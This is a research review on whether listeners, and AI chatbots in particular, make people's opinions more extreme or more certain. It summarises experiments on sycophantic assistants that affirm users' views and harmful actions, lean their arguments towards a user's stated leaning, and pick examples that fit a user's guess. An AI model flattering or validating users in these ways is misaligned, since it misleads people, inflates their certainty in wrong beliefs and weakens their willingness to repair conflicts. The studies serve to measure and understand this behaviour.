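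The reward is the most likely of the three to survive, because people can enjoy praise without believing it. That enjoyment might keep the tenant writing to the assistant, but even this is uncertain. Verplanck noted that the conversations were too short to show whether speakers would eventually tire of agreement, and left open whether agreement from someone they disliked would have had any effect.

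When a listener usually approves, an objection is stronger evidence than approval. If an assistant approves of 95% of people who are right and 90% of people who are wrong, its approval should raise a tenant's confidence only from 60% to 61%, but an objection should lower it to 43%. The tenant may not react that way, though. When Verplanck's students stopped agreeing, some speakers became angry, some changed the subject and others produced facts to defend themselves. Seven speakers left or fell silent before the ten minutes were up.

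## When talking to an accepting listener makes views milder

People often defend themselves when a listener stops agreeing with them. But in experiments where the listener disagreed openly, paid close attention and offered no counterarguments, people who spent ten minutes explaining an opinion came away with milder views. Premise 2 predicts the opposite, that giving reasons for a view strengthens it.

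*Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) describes high-quality listening as a combination of attention, comprehension and positive intention. A good listener looks at the speaker, paraphrases accurately, asks follow-up questions and doesn't judge. A listener can do all of this without agreeing. For example, a friend can tell the tenant "so you're worried that your neighbours will have to leave" while thinking that a rent cap is a terrible idea. People can also affirm a view without listening well, as when someone says "you make a strong case" after barely paying attention.

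### Ten minutes with someone who disagrees

Itzchakov and colleagues ran four experiments in Israel. In the first, 310 people watched a video of a conversation and imagined being the speaker. They expected to feel a warmer connection with a good listener than with an ordinary or a distracted one. The other three used real conversations over Zoom. Students read about a policy, gave their opinion and wrote a short essay explaining it. Some days later they talked about it for ten minutes with someone they learned held the opposite view. This person was a trained assistant who never argued back. The assistant listened attentively to some students and summarised what they said at least once. With others, the assistant gave little feedback and seemed distracted at some point.

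In the first of these conversation experiments, 170 students discussed returning undocumented migrants to Sudan. Those with a good listener felt their view was closer to the listener's (2.46 against 1.73 on a five-point scale, d = 0.78). The last two experiments also measured how extreme participants' views were before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Topic | People | Change in extremity with a good listener | Change in extremity with an ordinary listener |
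|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccination certificates | 195 | −0.37 | +0.15 (could be chance) |
| Universal basic income | 241 | −0.31 | +0.11 (could be chance) |

The falls amount to about 5 and 4 points on the tenant's 100-point scale. Both effects are fairly small, but the basic income experiment was preregistered. Its participants also believed the listener was another student, so they had less reason to please a researcher.

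A tenant at 65 might not move that far. In the basic income experiment, good listening made strong initial views milder but had no clear effect on mild ones. The tenant's 65 equals 1.2 on the extremity scale, while the average participant started at about 2.1. But the vaccination experiment showed no such difference. Neither experiment measured whether the change lasted beyond the session.

It is also unclear whether the students moved towards the middle or towards the listener, since every listener claimed to hold the opposite view and the two directions were the same. Good listening made the listener more likeable, and people may have moved towards the opinion of someone they liked. The women who summarised a speech about marijuana for an opponent of legalisation also became less favourable to legalisation, though nobody had listened to them especially well. Itzchakov and colleagues acknowledge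 that shared reality or a wish to return the listener's courtesy might contribute. Their best reply is that good listening had also changed people's attitudes in earlier experiments, where the listeners expressed no opinion.

### Milder and clearer at once

*I Am Aware of My Inconsistencies but Can Tolerate Them* (Itzchakov, Kluger and Castro, 2017) reports four laboratory studies on a range of topics. People who talked to an empathetic, non-judgemental listener became more aware of the contradictions in their own attitudes, and their attitudes became less extreme. Seeing both sides usually makes people feel torn, but good listening weakened that link, so people could recognise their mixed views without being as bothered by them. The effect on awareness was stronger in people who were generally more socially anxious or who had mixed views to start with. A tenant who supports a rent cap but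 worries about small landlords therefore seems a good candidate for this effect.

Good listening raised one part of certainty, clarity, in five experiments from 2018 that Itzchakov and colleagues cite. This may be surprising, since people who notice their own contradictions might be expected to become less certain. In one experiment, 98 students spoke for 15 minutes about a court decision to return the bodies of attackers to their families. Their listeners were either recent social work graduates, who had trained in listening, or business students. Talking to a trained listener raised clarity by 0.62 standard deviations. In another, the listener faced five computer screens behind the speaker, which either flickered as a distraction or stayed off. Speakers felt clearer by 0.59 standard deviations when the screens stayed off.

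The experiments suggest that listening raises clarity more than correctness. The researchers went further and concluded that it raises only clarity. But correctness also rose in both experiments, by 0.33 and 0.39 standard deviations, although either rise could be chance. People who feel clear about their view usually also feel that it is correct, so the researchers adjusted each measure for the other, and only the effect on clarity remained. In the experiment with the screens, "good" listening meant only that nothing distracted the listener, so the difference in clarity may come partly from bad listening making people less clear.

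Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007) found that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes people more certain of what their attitude is (clarity) but not more certain that it is right (correctness), whereas learning that other people agree raises correctness but not clarity. An assistant that only listens could therefore make the tenant surer of what they think, while one that agrees could make them surer of being right. People who are surer of being right are also more inclined to try to persuade others, which might make dinner with the sister more difficult.

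A good listener could therefore make the tenant's view milder but harder to change. Suppose support for the cap falls from 65 to 61 while certainty, mainly clarity, rises from 60 to 68. Petrocelli and colleagues found that clarity, like correctness, makes people more resistant to persuasion, so the tenant might defend the 61 more firmly than the original 65. The experiments with disagreeing listeners can't show whether this happens, because they measured certainty only before the conversation. But the 2017 and 2018 publications share some participants, so the fall in extremity and the rise in clarity come from overlapping groups of people.

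### Why being heard might soften a view

The proposed explanation is that people argue one-sidedly partly to protect themselves. Someone who expects a challenge has reason to hide their doubts, since admitting, for example, that a rent cap might hurt small landlords gives the other side an argument. An accepting listener removes that reason, so the speaker relaxes, feels closer to the listener and looks more openly at their own view, including its weaknesses. Itzchakov and colleagues call this last step self-insight.

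Their measurements fit this account. On a nine-point scale, students with a good listener gave higher ratings for whether the conversation had made them think more deeply or differently (5.79 against 4.19 in the vaccination experiment, 5.60 against 3.22 in the one on basic income). In the statistical analysis, good listening was linked to milder views through warmth towards the listener and then self-insight, but not when the researchers reversed the order of the two. But they didn't vary warmth or self-insight independently, and they asked about both only after the conversation. Students could well have said that the conversation made them think because they had noticed their views change.

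If this explanation is right, it is consistent with self-persuasion. The listener supplied no arguments, so the students' own thoughts probably made their views milder. A listener who makes it safe to mention doubts could make the speaker's search for reasons less biased. Premise 2 would then apply only to explanations that leave out the speaker's doubts.

This evidence comes largely from one overlapping group of researchers, and a test by others is less encouraging. *Listen for a change?* reports a field experiment, conducted over time, on the common belief that listening to people makes it easier to persuade them. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, the findings suggest that listening helps people connect but may not directly make persuasion more effective, and that what the persuader says, particularly personal stories, may matter more. The listeners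 in this experiment also tried to persuade, so it is not a failed replication of the studies in which listeners kept their arguments to themselves. It does cast some doubt on the explanation that being heard makes people less defensive, because that should also make them more receptive to an opposing case.

### Explaining how a policy works

The kind of explanation people give may also make their views milder. The tenant could tell an assistant why a rent cap is fair, or could try to explain how one would work. That would mean describing who would set the limit, what would happen when a tenant moved out, and what landlords would do with flats that were no longer profitable. Explaining how a cap would work is much harder than saying why it is fair, and it might reveal how little the tenant knows.

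Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, tested this with policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies and then explained in detail how two of them work. Their ratings of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among those who had also given their position beforehand, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a maximum of 3, equivalent to about 2 points on the tenant's scale. The people who were least certain after explaining held the mildest positions.

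The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Only explaining made people's positions milder. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that someone listing reasons can appeal to a value or a feeling, which doesn't require knowing how the policy works. In a third experiment, people who explained how policies work also gave less money to advocacy groups.

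This moderation has not replicated, which is unfortunate because an assistant could easily have used the remedy by asking the tenant how the cap would work. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists two publications that tried and failed to repeat the result. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications, two of the second experiment (with 306 and 405 people) and one of the third (with 343). People again thought they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become reliably milder. According to FORRT, Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions, the opposite of the original result.

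People still discover their own ignorance when they explain their views. The tenant may well find that they can't say how a cap would deal with empty flats. But they can still support the cap as strongly as before, perhaps because they care most about neighbours being able to stay and assume that experts can work out the details.

The other half of the contrast, that listing reasons makes people more extreme, is also uncertain. Jack Blumenau tested whether giving reasons for political positions makes people's attitudes more coherent, less polarised and more stable. According to a PoliSciData summary, *Why Asking Voters to Explain Their Views Doesn't Change Much*, it had little effect. If giving reasons by itself does little in either direction, the clear shifts at Lund University may have depended on people defending an answer they hadn't actually given.

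### Whether a chatbot can listen

A chatbot can paraphrase, ask questions and avoid judging, though it can't make eye contact. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested whether listening this way is enough to make views milder. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans rated their views on four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. They then wrote at least three sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme, and sent at least six messages to GPT-4o-mini, which they knew was an AI.

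Every chatbot that discussed politics argued against the participant. One did so bluntly. Another was instructed to hedge and acknowledge the participant's view, and it ended its messages with active listening, mainly questions. The first experiment included a third version that hedged and acknowledged the participant's view but didn't use the listening techniques. A control group chatted about firefighters. In the second experiment, participants rated the listening chatbot as a better listener than the blunt one by 3.5 standard deviations, a very large difference.

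Compared with the control group, people became less extreme by 0.27 standard deviations after talking to the listening chatbot and by 0.28 after talking to the blunt one, so listening added nothing to the effect of the counterarguments. But people who talked to the listening chatbot felt warmer towards humans who disagreed with them than people who talked to the blunt one did (d = 0.55 on a scale from cold to warm), and they were more willing to talk to such a person in future (d = 0.29). They also became more willing to admit that they might be wrong about the issue.

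Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, cite this work as evidence that chatbots may reduce polarisation through active listening. That is right about people's feelings towards opponents but misleading about their opinions. Their own experiment, with 527 Americans, also suggests this. Some participants defended their own view against a GPT-5.1 chatbot that took the other side, while others wrote an essay without a chatbot. Those who argued with the chatbot moved further towards the other side than the essay writers did (d = 0.43). For people defending their own view, it made little difference whether the chatbot tried to win the argument or looked for common ground. The comparison with the essay writers is shaky, because there were only 58 of them and some had to argue against their own view.

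Neither experiment tested the condition that matters most for the tenant, a chatbot that agreed or that listened without arguing, as the assistants in Israel did. The nearest case is the model that Frantzi and colleagues instructed only to keep a conversation about feminism going, but it introduced new facts or examples in most of its conversations. People can feel that a chatbot is listening to them, and a chatbot that argues back can make their views milder, but it isn't known whether a chatbot could do so by listening alone.

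### A summary and a question

Suppose the tenant writes a long message about the cap, and the assistant replies, "You want a cap because your neighbours are having to leave, but you worry that small landlords might sell up. Is that right, and which matters more to you?" Is this reply acceptance, affirmation or neither?

Judging by its wording, the assistant's reply is accepting, because it shows understanding and includes the doubt as well as the reason, without approving of anything. This is close to what the trained listeners in Israel did. But their speakers already knew that the listener disagreed, so they couldn't mistake an accurate summary for support. The tenant doesn't have that knowledge, and after a month of agreement may assume that the assistant is on their side. Their own argument, repeated back to them, may also sound like approval, as Brauer and colleagues suspected.

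There is some evidence that people can tell good listening from agreement. In the 2018 experiment with social work graduates, speakers didn't know their listener's politics, and the researchers found no sign that good listening led them to assume those politics were closer to their own. With 98 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the listeners had no history of agreeing with everything. If the tenant does hear the reply as agreement, it works as an affirmation whatever its wording, and it could make the tenant surer of being right. Listening alone does this much less, if at all.

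The choice of question also matters because it determines what the tenant thinks about next. "Which matters more to you?" prompts the tenant to weigh the neighbours against the small landlords. A listener could ask "Why do you feel so strongly about your neighbours?" with just as much attention and as little judgement, but the tenant would probably answer with another reason for the cap.

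## Experiments with people talking to agreeable chatbots

The trained listeners in Israel never told speakers that they were right, but AI assistants often do. Several groups of researchers have measured how this affects people's opinions. One group found that agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while another found that a sycophantic assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together. These main results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups gave their assistants different instructions and compared them with different things.

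### How often assistants agree

The results of such experiments apply to ordinary use only if their chatbots agree with users about as often as ordinary assistants do. Cheng and colleagues measured how often assistants agree in the final version of their paper, published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

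For the advice requests, Reddit users and professional columnists affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The chart in *Science* labels each model with its difference from that 39%, and the differences average 48. These appear to be percentage points, which suggests that the models affirmed the user's action about 87% of the time. A relative increase of 48% would put the rate at only 58%. The models also sided with the writers of 51% of the Reddit posts and affirmed 47% of the harmful actions.

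None of these figures measures how often chatbots agree with people in ordinary conversation. The figures for advice requests and harmful actions exclude replies that took no explicit position, which were more than two-thirds of a typical model's replies to the advice requests. For the Reddit posts, Cheng and colleagues asked the models for a one-word verdict, and a model that guessed at random would have sided with about half of the writers. They included no posts whose writers the community had cleared, so it is unclear how much of the 51% reflects flattery rather than leniency or error.

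For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote messages in which a user describes one of 30 decisions and mentions which way they are leaning, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies. Another model counted the arguments for and against the leaning in each reply, rather than recording the reply's verdict. Every model gave more arguments for the leaning than against it, and this slant has shown no clear trend since 2024. The test included leading consumer models from September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1, so it is a better guide to current assistants than results from 2025.

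How much a chatbot agrees also depends on how the user phrases a message. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users expressed the same claim without asking anything, sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher. In tests by Fanous and colleagues on mathematical and medical questions, which Iyer summarises, models were most likely to adopt a user's mistaken answer when the user backed it with citations. A tenant who writes "would a rent cap work?" may therefore get a fairly balanced reply, while one who explains at length why it would work, as in the argument for entrenchment, probably gets more agreement.

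### Chatbots told to validate political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the results that best fit that argument, from three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four versions of the conversation. In three of them, the model had instructions to validate the person's view, instructions to question it and raise other perspectives, or no instructions. In the fourth, the control, it talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

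Iyer reports that people who talked to the validating chatbot became 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, compared with the control group. If these are points on a 100-point scale, one short conversation would raise the tenant's support for the cap from 65 to about 68 and their certainty from 60 to about 64. People who talked to the questioning chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme and, according to Rathje and colleagues, also less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the same experiments more cautiously, writing that chatbots with such instructions "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

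The chatbot without instructions is closest to what people use at home. It did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the standard models had no effect on attitudes to the four topics. The first experiment had only about 270 people per group, so it could have missed an effect of about a point, but an effect as large as the validating chatbot's would probably have shown up.

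In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of the validating chatbot's behaviour caused its effects. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the validating and questioning chatbots supplied facts, and others supplied none. Among people who got facts, those with a validating chatbot ended up more extreme than those with a questioning one. Among people who got no facts, the type of chatbot made no difference to how extreme they ended up. Rathje and colleagues concluded that the effect on attitudes came from one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from validation.

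This comes close to comparing the "strong case" and three-facts versions of the tenant's month, and it suggests that approval alone has little effect on attitudes. A conversation without facts could still have an effect, because explaining a view to a chatbot that agrees and defending it against one that disagrees might both strengthen it by about the same amount.

People who had talked to a validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw that chatbot as unbiased, whereas people saw the questioning one as highly biased. This suggests that users often don't realise how readily an assistant approves of what they say, at least after one short conversation.

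### Who was right in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied a more personal kind of opinion, how well someone thinks they behaved in a conflict, such as the tenant's quarrel with the landlord. In two of their three experiments, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. The community had blamed the writers of these posts, but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either defended or criticised the writer's behaviour.

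In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. To take part, they had to recall a conflict very similar to an example, such as one in which they had excluded someone. About half of those recruited could not. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The table shows how much higher or lower people's seven-point ratings were after approval than after criticism.

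| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In the imagined conflicts, people also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

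These are large effects for a single reply or conversation, but the comparison was with an AI that condemned what people had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group without an AI, and people rated how right they felt only at the end. So approval may have raised people's conviction, criticism may have lowered it, or both.

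Much of the difference between the groups may have come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues also give each difference as a percentage of the critical group's average, so both groups' averages can be roughly calculated. People who got approval averaged about 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 in the three experiments, while people who got criticism averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. The effect was smaller in the live conversations because people still felt fairly sure of themselves after the chatbot criticised them. Perhaps this was because they were defending something they had really done.

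The live experiment is still relevant to ordinary use because its approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. A tenant who describes the quarrel to a default assistant will probably get a similar response and come away surer of being in the right than after talking to a critic. It is unclear whether they would be surer than if they had talked to nobody.

Approving replies made people feel equally right whether they believed a person or an AI had written them, even though they trusted the supposed person more. This supports premise 4, that people hear assistants as listeners who share their view. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits the Cologne finding that trust in the listener matters. Participants frequently called the approving chatbots "objective" or "fair".

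The results give less support to premise 2. Approval made more difference in the imagined conflicts, where people had explained nothing to the AI before reading its reply, than in the live conversations. An AI's reply can evidently change how right people feel even when they haven't argued for anything.

### Thirty decisions and a ready-made message

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann included a no-chat control. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions drawn from a set of 30. For example, they chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to talk for about three minutes with one of two chatbots.

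Conlon and Schwardmann designed the standard chatbot to resemble products such as ChatGPT and instructed it to be friendly and brief. A second chatbot had the same instructions, plus one to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Both were sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments that the standard chatbot raised favoured the person's leaning, compared with 77% for the second. The second was more one-sided than any of the 102 models the researchers tested separately, and the standard one was slightly more one-sided than most of them.

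For each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned up, towards a higher number such as sending more money, with people who leaned down. They measured the effect of a chatbot as:

change in the gap = change among people leaning up − change among people leaning down

The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations, relative to people who decided without a chat. A positive result means the chatbot pushed the two groups apart, and a negative result means it brought them together.

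| Chatbot | People leaning up | People leaning down | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.11 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 (could be chance) |

Without a chat, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the standard chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. If supporters of rent caps averaged 65 and opponents 35, the same effect would move them to about 62 and 38. The extra sycophancy cancelled this moderating effect but did not reverse it. It had a larger effect with GPT-5.2, the newer of the two models, than with GPT-4o, which still narrowed the gap slightly when given the extra instruction. GPT-5.2 did not.

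Few researchers expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, from fields such as economics, psychology and computer science, to predict what the standard chatbot would do if it was sycophantic. About 82% predicted that it would push the groups apart, and only 10% that it would bring them together by at least as much as it did. The survey defined sycophancy and asked about it first, which may have encouraged pessimistic answers. Nearly three-quarters of the experts who predicted convergence wrongly implied that more sycophancy would produce more of it, perhaps because they thought obvious flattery makes people think again. Only 2.4% of all the experts predicted both that the standard chatbot would bring people together and that sycophancy pushes them apart.

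The results on confidence are more mixed. After talking to the standard chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. On questions with a right answer, they also got 0.12 standard deviations closer to it, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Similarly, speakers with a good listener felt clearer about their views even as those views became milder.

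Conlon and Schwardmann also asked how sure people were that the right choice lay on one side of a threshold, such as above or below $1.50. The standard chatbot did not push the two groups apart on this measure, but the more sycophantic one did, by 0.12 standard deviations (reported only in an appendix). An assistant instructed to make people feel confident can therefore make them more certain without making their choices more extreme.

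The experiment is a weak test of self-persuasion because people barely had to explain themselves. Each conversation began with a ready-made message that described the decision and the person's leaning, but gave no reasons for it. People could edit this message before sending it, but did so in only about 14% of cases. In the decision about sending money to a stranger, the ready-made message was 38 words long. People sent an average of 84 words per conversation, so if that figure includes the opening message, they typically wrote fewer than 50 words of their own. One person choosing between savings and shares wrote lines such as "it would bother me" and "yes alot better".

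Most of the decisions also have little in common with a political opinion. The gap between the two groups shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. But in the moral tasks, which include the question about incomes and inflation, it shrank by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the others. Both the 0.07 reduction and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether a default assistant would moderate an opinion like the tenant's.

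### An assistant with an opinion of its own

In the experiments so far, the assistant's agreement depended on what the person had said. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) instead gave the assistant an opinion beforehand in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. In their experiment, 1,000 people in the UK answered four questions about a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich or whether space exploration is worth the money, discussed it with GPT-5 for three to five minutes, and then answered the questions again. The researchers told GPT-5 to argue for a randomly chosen side, so it agreed with some people and disagreed with others by chance.

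On average, opinions moved towards the model's side by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People found the model more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their answers more when it did not. This comparison is biased against finding an effect of agreement, because people whose first answers happen to be stronger than usual tend to give milder ones a few minutes later, regardless of the conversation. That drift looks like persuasion when the model disagrees and hides any strengthening when it agrees. Eder and colleagues had no control group, so they could not measure the drift.

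*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed, compared with 33% after one that reinforced their view and 31% after a balanced one. The experiment had only 83 participants, and the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance. These percentages also don't show how many people's opinions became more extreme.

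Default assistants seem less likely than objective ones to make people doubt their views. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a chatbot told to be objective, but in only 3.6% of those with the default version. Even if a default assistant doesn't strengthen someone's view, they might keep one that a more critical assistant would have led them to doubt.

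### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between the results disappears when they are grouped by the assistant's instructions and by what the researchers compared the assistant with.

| Assistant | Compared with no chat on the subject | Compared with a less agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Told to agree | Rathje and colleagues: attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann: choices no further apart, but more certainty about the original leaning | Rathje and colleagues: attitudes more extreme if the chatbots supplied facts. Cheng and colleagues: people more convinced they were right |
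| Default, or designed to resemble it | Rathje and colleagues: no significant change in extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann: choices closer together | *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*: confidence fell less often |

The clearest signs of entrenchment come from assistants instructed to agree. Neither of the two experiments with a control group found that a default assistant made people more extreme. The friendly GPT-4o with no assigned view also did not push the two sides apart when it discussed feminism with people in the UK. These default assistants were somewhat sycophantic, but they also raised points against people's own side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, more than a third of the standard chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning.

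The apparent size of the effect depends on the comparison group. In Rathje and colleagues' figures, people who talked to the validating chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than those who talked to the questioning one, but nearly half of that gap came from the questioning chatbot making people milder. Without the control group, the whole gap could have looked like the effect of agreement. The results from Cheng and colleagues could be misread in this way.

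Another difference is that Rathje and colleagues asked for attitudes, while Conlon and Schwardmann asked for decisions, many of them with real money at stake. Someone can raise a rating of gun control by three points without losing anything, and may do so just to express how sure they feel, as people may have done in Norris's experiment with colours. The more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people more certain of their leanings but did not change their choices. Some of the extremity that Rathje and colleagues measured may therefore reflect how certain people felt.

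People are also more committed to their views on some of these subjects than on others. Hardly anyone has a settled view on how many counting tasks to do for 25 cents each, so a few facts from a chatbot can easily change people's minds. Many Americans have held a view on abortion for years, and may accept the facts that support it and dismiss the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might do more to reinforce opinions tied to people's identity. It might also do more harm when people need to test their own ideas. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) offers evidence of this from a rule-discovery experiment. But commitment can't be the whole explanation, because the default chatbots did not entrench attitudes to gun control or abortion either.

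Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users have learned to expect flattery from an assistant, discount it and keep the useful information, so sycophancy would do harm only when it exceeds what they expect. The chatbot brought people closer together by 0.26 standard deviations among those who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among those who used it less. That fits the idea, although frequent users may differ in other ways. It fits less well with the people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments who saw a validating chatbot as unbiased. If the idea is right, the tenant is most at risk when an assistant suddenly becomes more agreeable, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, because a discount learned from the old version would be too small.

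All of these results on attitudes, certainty and choices come from single, short sessions. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment talked to a chatbot six or seven times in about an hour. The chatbot's effect on their choices showed no trend across conversations, but each conversation was about a new decision. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but they studied how sycophantic AI changes the way people approach their closest relationships. Their findings might apply to the tenant's relationship with the sister, but not to the tenant's views on the rent cap.

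## Whether the user's words or the assistant's do the work

In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, most people sent a ready-made message that stated their leaning but gave no reasons for it, and the chatbot's reply still changed their choices. A chat could likewise entrench people's views without any self-persuasion. If the tenant writes that a rent cap is fair, the assistant may respond to that stated view with three facts in favour of caps, and those facts may raise the tenant's support. The tenant's words would then work like a search query. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites research on searches such as "caffeine health risks", which found that people often search for what they already suspect and don't notice that the query has slanted the results.

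If the tenant's own words strengthen their view, writing 300 words of reasons should strengthen it more than writing "I lean towards the cap", even if the assistant's reply is the same. If the assistant's evidence strengthens it, the same reply should have the same effect in both cases. Evidence can't explain every such change, because competitive debaters who prepared without any research still came to believe the side they had drawn. But it might explain most of the change in people's views during conversations with assistants.

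### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically how selected evidence could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. They start from a puzzle published in 1960 by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" usually tests the guess with a triple that fits it, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is broader, the triple fits that too, so the test seems to confirm a wrong guess.

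In the model, a user forms beliefs about the possible rules, guesses one with a probability that matches how likely they think it is, and tells the assistant their guess. An unbiased assistant ignores the guess and gives an example of the true rule, while a sycophantic one gives an example of the guessed rule. Either way, the user assumes the example comes from the true rule and updates their beliefs.

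For example, suppose there are only two possible rules and the user thinks them equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 triples, and the broad rule allows those 10 and 90 others. Each of those 10 triples has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. Seeing one therefore multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by ten and raises the user's belief in it from 0.50 to 0.91. A second raises it to 0.99. This reasoning would be correct if the triples came from the true rule. But once the user has guessed the narrow rule, a sycophantic assistant will produce a triple that fits it whichever rule is true, so the triples are no evidence and the user should have stayed at 0.50.

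The table shows what would happen to 1,000 such users if the broad rule were true.

| | Assistant draws from each user's guess | Assistant draws from the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the narrow rule after one triple | 550 users at 0.91, 450 at 0 | 100 users at 0.91, 900 at 0 |
| Belief in the narrow rule after two triples | 505 users at 0.99, 495 at 0 | 10 users at 0.99, 990 at 0 |
| Average belief after two triples | 0.50 | 0.01 |

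In the first round with the sycophantic assistant, all 500 users who guess the narrow rule get a triple that fits it. Of the 500 who guess the broad rule, 50 happen to get a triple that also fits the narrow rule, and the other 450 get a triple that rules it out.

Batista and Griffiths prove that the average stays put in general, not only in this example. The average new belief in a rule is:

sum over all examples of (chance of getting the example × belief in the rule after seeing it)

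By Bayes' rule, a user's belief in a rule after seeing an example is the old belief times the chance of that example under the rule, divided by the overall chance the user gave to seeing it. Users guess each rule in proportion to their beliefs, and the assistant draws its examples from their guesses, so the actual chance of each example equals the chance the user gave it. These two chances cancel when we average over the possible examples, so the average new belief equals the old one. The users as a group learn nothing about which rule is true, though individual users become surer of one rule or the other.

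The same could happen with factual beliefs behind the tenant's opinion, such as whether rent caps discourage building. Half the city might suspect that they do and half that they don't. If assistants showed each half the studies that support its view, nearly everyone could become more certain while the average belief stayed the same. Researchers who looked only at the average would find no effect.

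### Guessing the rule with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the model on 557 people, with GPT-5.1 as the chatbot and "three even numbers" as the rule. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied a new triple in each later round. In all three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups.

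| Triples the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Change in confidence from first round to third |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1, with no instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, with instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, led 11.8% of its users to the rule.

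People who got random triples found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot, even though their confidence had fallen sharply. The default chatbot raised people's confidence in guesses that were nearly always wrong. This is good evidence that people can become wrongly certain without persuading themselves, since participants only had to state a guess, not argue for it.

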